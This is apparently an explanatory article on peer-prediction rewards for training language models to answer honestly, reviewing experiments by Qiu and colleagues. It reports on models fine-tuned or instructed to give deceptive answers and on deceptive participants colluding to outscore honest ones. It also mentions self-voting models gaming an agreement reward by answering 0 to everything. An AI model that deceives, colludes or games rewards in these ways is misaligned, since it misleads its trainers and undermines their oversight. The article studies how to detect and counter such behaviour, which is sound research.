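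Qiu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a puzzle that asks how many times a circle of radius 1 rotates as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. Most people say 3, the ratio of the radii, but the correct answer is 4, because going around the larger circle adds one rotation. Someone who knows this can guess that others will say 3, but people who say 3 are unlikely to predict an answer of 4. A better-informed participant can predict a less informed one's answer, but usually not the other way round.

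### What the theorems guarantee

As their main guarantee, Qiu and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that no participant can raise its expected score by changing only its own behavior. They also prove that no other equilibrium has a higher expected score. The theorem assumes that all participants and experts share the same prior, or initial beliefs about how the participants' answers are related.

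In an honest equilibrium, a participant's expected score against one target is the mutual information between the participant's answer and the target's, which measures how much knowing one answer reduces uncertainty about the other. A participant that lies or leaves something out is processing its original answer, and processing cannot increase that answer's mutual information with the target's.

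Different models rarely have identical priors. A second theorem therefore allows them to differ, provided that the priors of participants and experts come from the same distribution. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the numbers of participants and experts are both at least

16(I₀ + L₀)/ε × ln((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ)

Here ε is the most a participant could gain by being dishonest, and |A| is the number of possible answers. I₀ limits how strongly one participant's answer can affect the probability of another's, and L₀ limits how far the models' priors can differ. With four possible answers, I₀ = L₀ = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 1,470 participants and the same number of experts. The training experiment used four participants and one expert. Smaller groups may work in practice, but this theorem does not show that they do.

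Even if an honest equilibrium exists, training may also never reach it. Feng, Yu and Chen point out in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* that the usual truthfulness result assumes Bayesian agents, which update their beliefs by the rules of probability. A language model is instead trained by following gradients.

### Restoring truthful answers with a very small model

Qiu and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then tried to restore that accuracy with peer prediction. The participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them instructed to deceive, and the expert was SmolLM-135M, which has 135 million parameters. The questions came from a collection of about 37,000 in mathematics, science, law and other subjects, and the method did not use their correct answers.

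Training on 120,000 pairs of responses restored most of the lost accuracy. It worked better than asking SmolLM-135M, or even a 7-billion-parameter model, to judge the responses directly.

The expert was about 60 times smaller than the policy, but the participants were not weaker than the policy. Three of the four were apparently honest copies of the original model, so the good responses came from a model that already had the ability the policy had lost. The expert only had to help distinguish those responses from deceptive ones. The result is useful to a trainer who suspects a capable model of lying, but it doesn't test whether weaker participants can improve a stronger policy.

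### Why a weaker expert can detect deception better

In a second set of experiments, Qiu and colleagues gave copies of one model different instructions, so that some answered honestly and others tried to deceive. They measured how well the scores identified the honest ones. A judge model that graded each answer from 1 to 10 did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction became more reliable as the size gap grew, and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert.

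Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror and the participants to a defendant and an informant. A capable juror can work out most of the case alone, so the informant's testimony changes little. A weak juror depends on it, so an honest informant helps a lot and a dishonest one does a lot of damage, which makes the difference between the honest and dishonest informants' scores larger.

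The pattern is not entirely regular. The next table shows how often the honest participant scored higher than the other when both were Qwen2.5-7B. Random scores would give 50%.

| Expert | Honest participant scored higher |
|---|---|
| SmolLM-360M | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 80.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.1% |

The small experts did well and the 7-billion-parameter expert did almost as well, but the 3-billion-parameter expert did worse than chance. A trainer would have to test each expert on questions with known answers before relying on it, as Qiu and colleagues recommend.

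Honest answers tend to be alike, so the method might simply have rewarded answers that resembled the majority. To check this, Qiu and colleagues repeated the tests with participants from different model families, and separately with equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants. Larger gaps still helped in both cases. They also helped with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, without instructions to deceive.

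### Honesty is not competence

Peer prediction gives participants a reason to report what they believe, which corrects the problem of a deceptive model withholding a better answer. It does not necessarily correct an honest model that is wrong, because that model has no better answer to report.

Qiu and colleagues also found that peer-prediction training had little effect on models that had not learned to deceive, so the recovery in the main experiment looks like elicitation.

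The reward could still teach a policy something in principle. Suppose a policy might give either of two answers, and one better predicts the references because that answer and the references both depend on the truth. The reward will then favor that answer. This requires scores that distinguish right answers from honest mistakes. Qiu and colleagues tested this by measuring the correlation between scores and correctness for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

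| Parameters of the scoring model | Peer prediction | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction worked better than judging when the scoring models were very small, but worse when they were larger. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones.

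Qiu and colleagues attribute the low correlations to comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no label, but this explains only part of the result. A normally distributed score that perfectly separated two equally large groups would still have a correlation of 0.80, and this kind of comparison cannot make a correlation negative. Averages over whole subjects match accuracy better, with a correlation of 0.50 overall and 0.80 in mathematics, but −0.56 in general knowledge. However, training depends on individual scores, which can be noisy even when their averages are accurate.

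### Uninformative answers, collusion and different priors

Another equilibrium is for all participants to give the same fixed answer to every question, since none can gain by changing alone. This earns the maximum reward for agreement, which is how self-voting models learned to answer 0 to everything. Peer prediction gives it no reward, because a fixed answer contains no information about another participant's answer.

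Other bad equilibria are harder to exclude. If all participants always swapped "yes" and "no", and the expert learned to expect this, their answers would be just as predictive as honest ones and earn the same score. Under the theorem, no equilibrium earns more than honesty, but others can earn as much.

Participants can also agree on something easier than the truth. Lu and colleagues cite a study of students grading each other's work in which everyone could do well by using a shortcut. Two reviews of a scientific paper may likewise predict each other only because both repeat its abstract. Lu and colleagues therefore show the predicting model the abstract first, so that a review earns credit only for what it adds. This change lowered the scores of reviews written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 relative to human ones. For mathematics problems, a trainer could similarly show the expert the popular wrong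 solution before calculating the score, but would need to know which solution that is.

Collusion is a more serious problem, because the theorem only considers one participant changing its behavior at a time. Qiu and colleagues tested groups of four Llama-3.1-8B participants. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive participant scored lower than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive participants scored higher. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest participants still scored higher when two were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were.

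Qiu and colleagues suggest using large, diverse groups to make collusion harder, but call this a heuristic, not a robust solution. Weak references may also make the same mistakes without coordinating, which would have much the same effect as collusion. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that ten judges with an average error correlation of 0.21 provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Adding similar models may therefore provide little of the diversity this defense requires.

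The same applies to the assumption about priors. The second theorem replaces identical priors with a large, representative sample of them, but a strong policy and its weak references may not come from the same population. *Peer Truth Serum* describes a more basic problem, in which two participants observe different things but still have the same expectations about a peer's answer. A payment based only on their reports then gives both a reason to say the same thing, so one of them has to be untruthful.

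### Questions on which the references know nothing

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a policy has no incentive to report information that no other participant has, because such information does not help predict anyone else's answer. Unlike an agreement reward, peer prediction would not necessarily penalize the policy for being right alone, but it would not reward the policy either. Every reward that relies only on the references' reports has this limit.

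Prelec and colleagues constructed two questions that show a first version of the limit. One asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and the other asks whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. The figures are for ideal voters.

| | Philadelphia (right answer: no) | Columbia (right answer: yes) |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
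| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Share that would vote yes if the other answer were right | 95% | 17% |
| Average forecast of yes votes | 81% | 42% |

The votes and confidences are identical on both questions, so any reward based only on them treats "yes" the same way on both and cannot favor the right answer each time. Forecasts of the vote distinguish the two questions, because yes votes fall short of the forecast for Philadelphia and exceed it for Columbia.

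Forecasts help here because some voters have relevant evidence and all of them know how votes depend on the truth. If the references lack that knowledge, they may make the same forecasts for questions with different answers. Suppose they answer the rolling-circle puzzle and a second question, in which the same circle rolls along a straight line of length 6π. The circle's circumference is 2π, so the correct answer to the second question is 3. References that don't understand how the questions differ could answer 3 to both, with the same confidence and the same forecast that everyone else will say 3.

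A reward computed from these reports must give each answer, 3 or 4, the same score on both questions. If it scores 4 above 3 on the first question, where 4 is right, it also does so on the second, where 4 is wrong.

Suppose that in a class of two-option questions, each option is right half the time, whatever the references report. For any particular set of reports, let the reward be r_A for option A and r_B for option B. The right answer then earns (r_A + r_B)/2 on average, and so does the wrong one. This holds for any reward formula and any number of references. If one option is right more often than the other, a reward can favor that option, but the advantage comes from knowing how often it is right, not from the reports.

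A policy that reasons correctly about the rolling circle would answer 4 to the first question and 3 to the second, which does distinguish them. But using those answers as evidence would let the policy grade itself again. To break the tie independently, the trainer needs a reference that can distinguish the questions, a known answer, or a program that simulates the rolling circle and counts its rotations.
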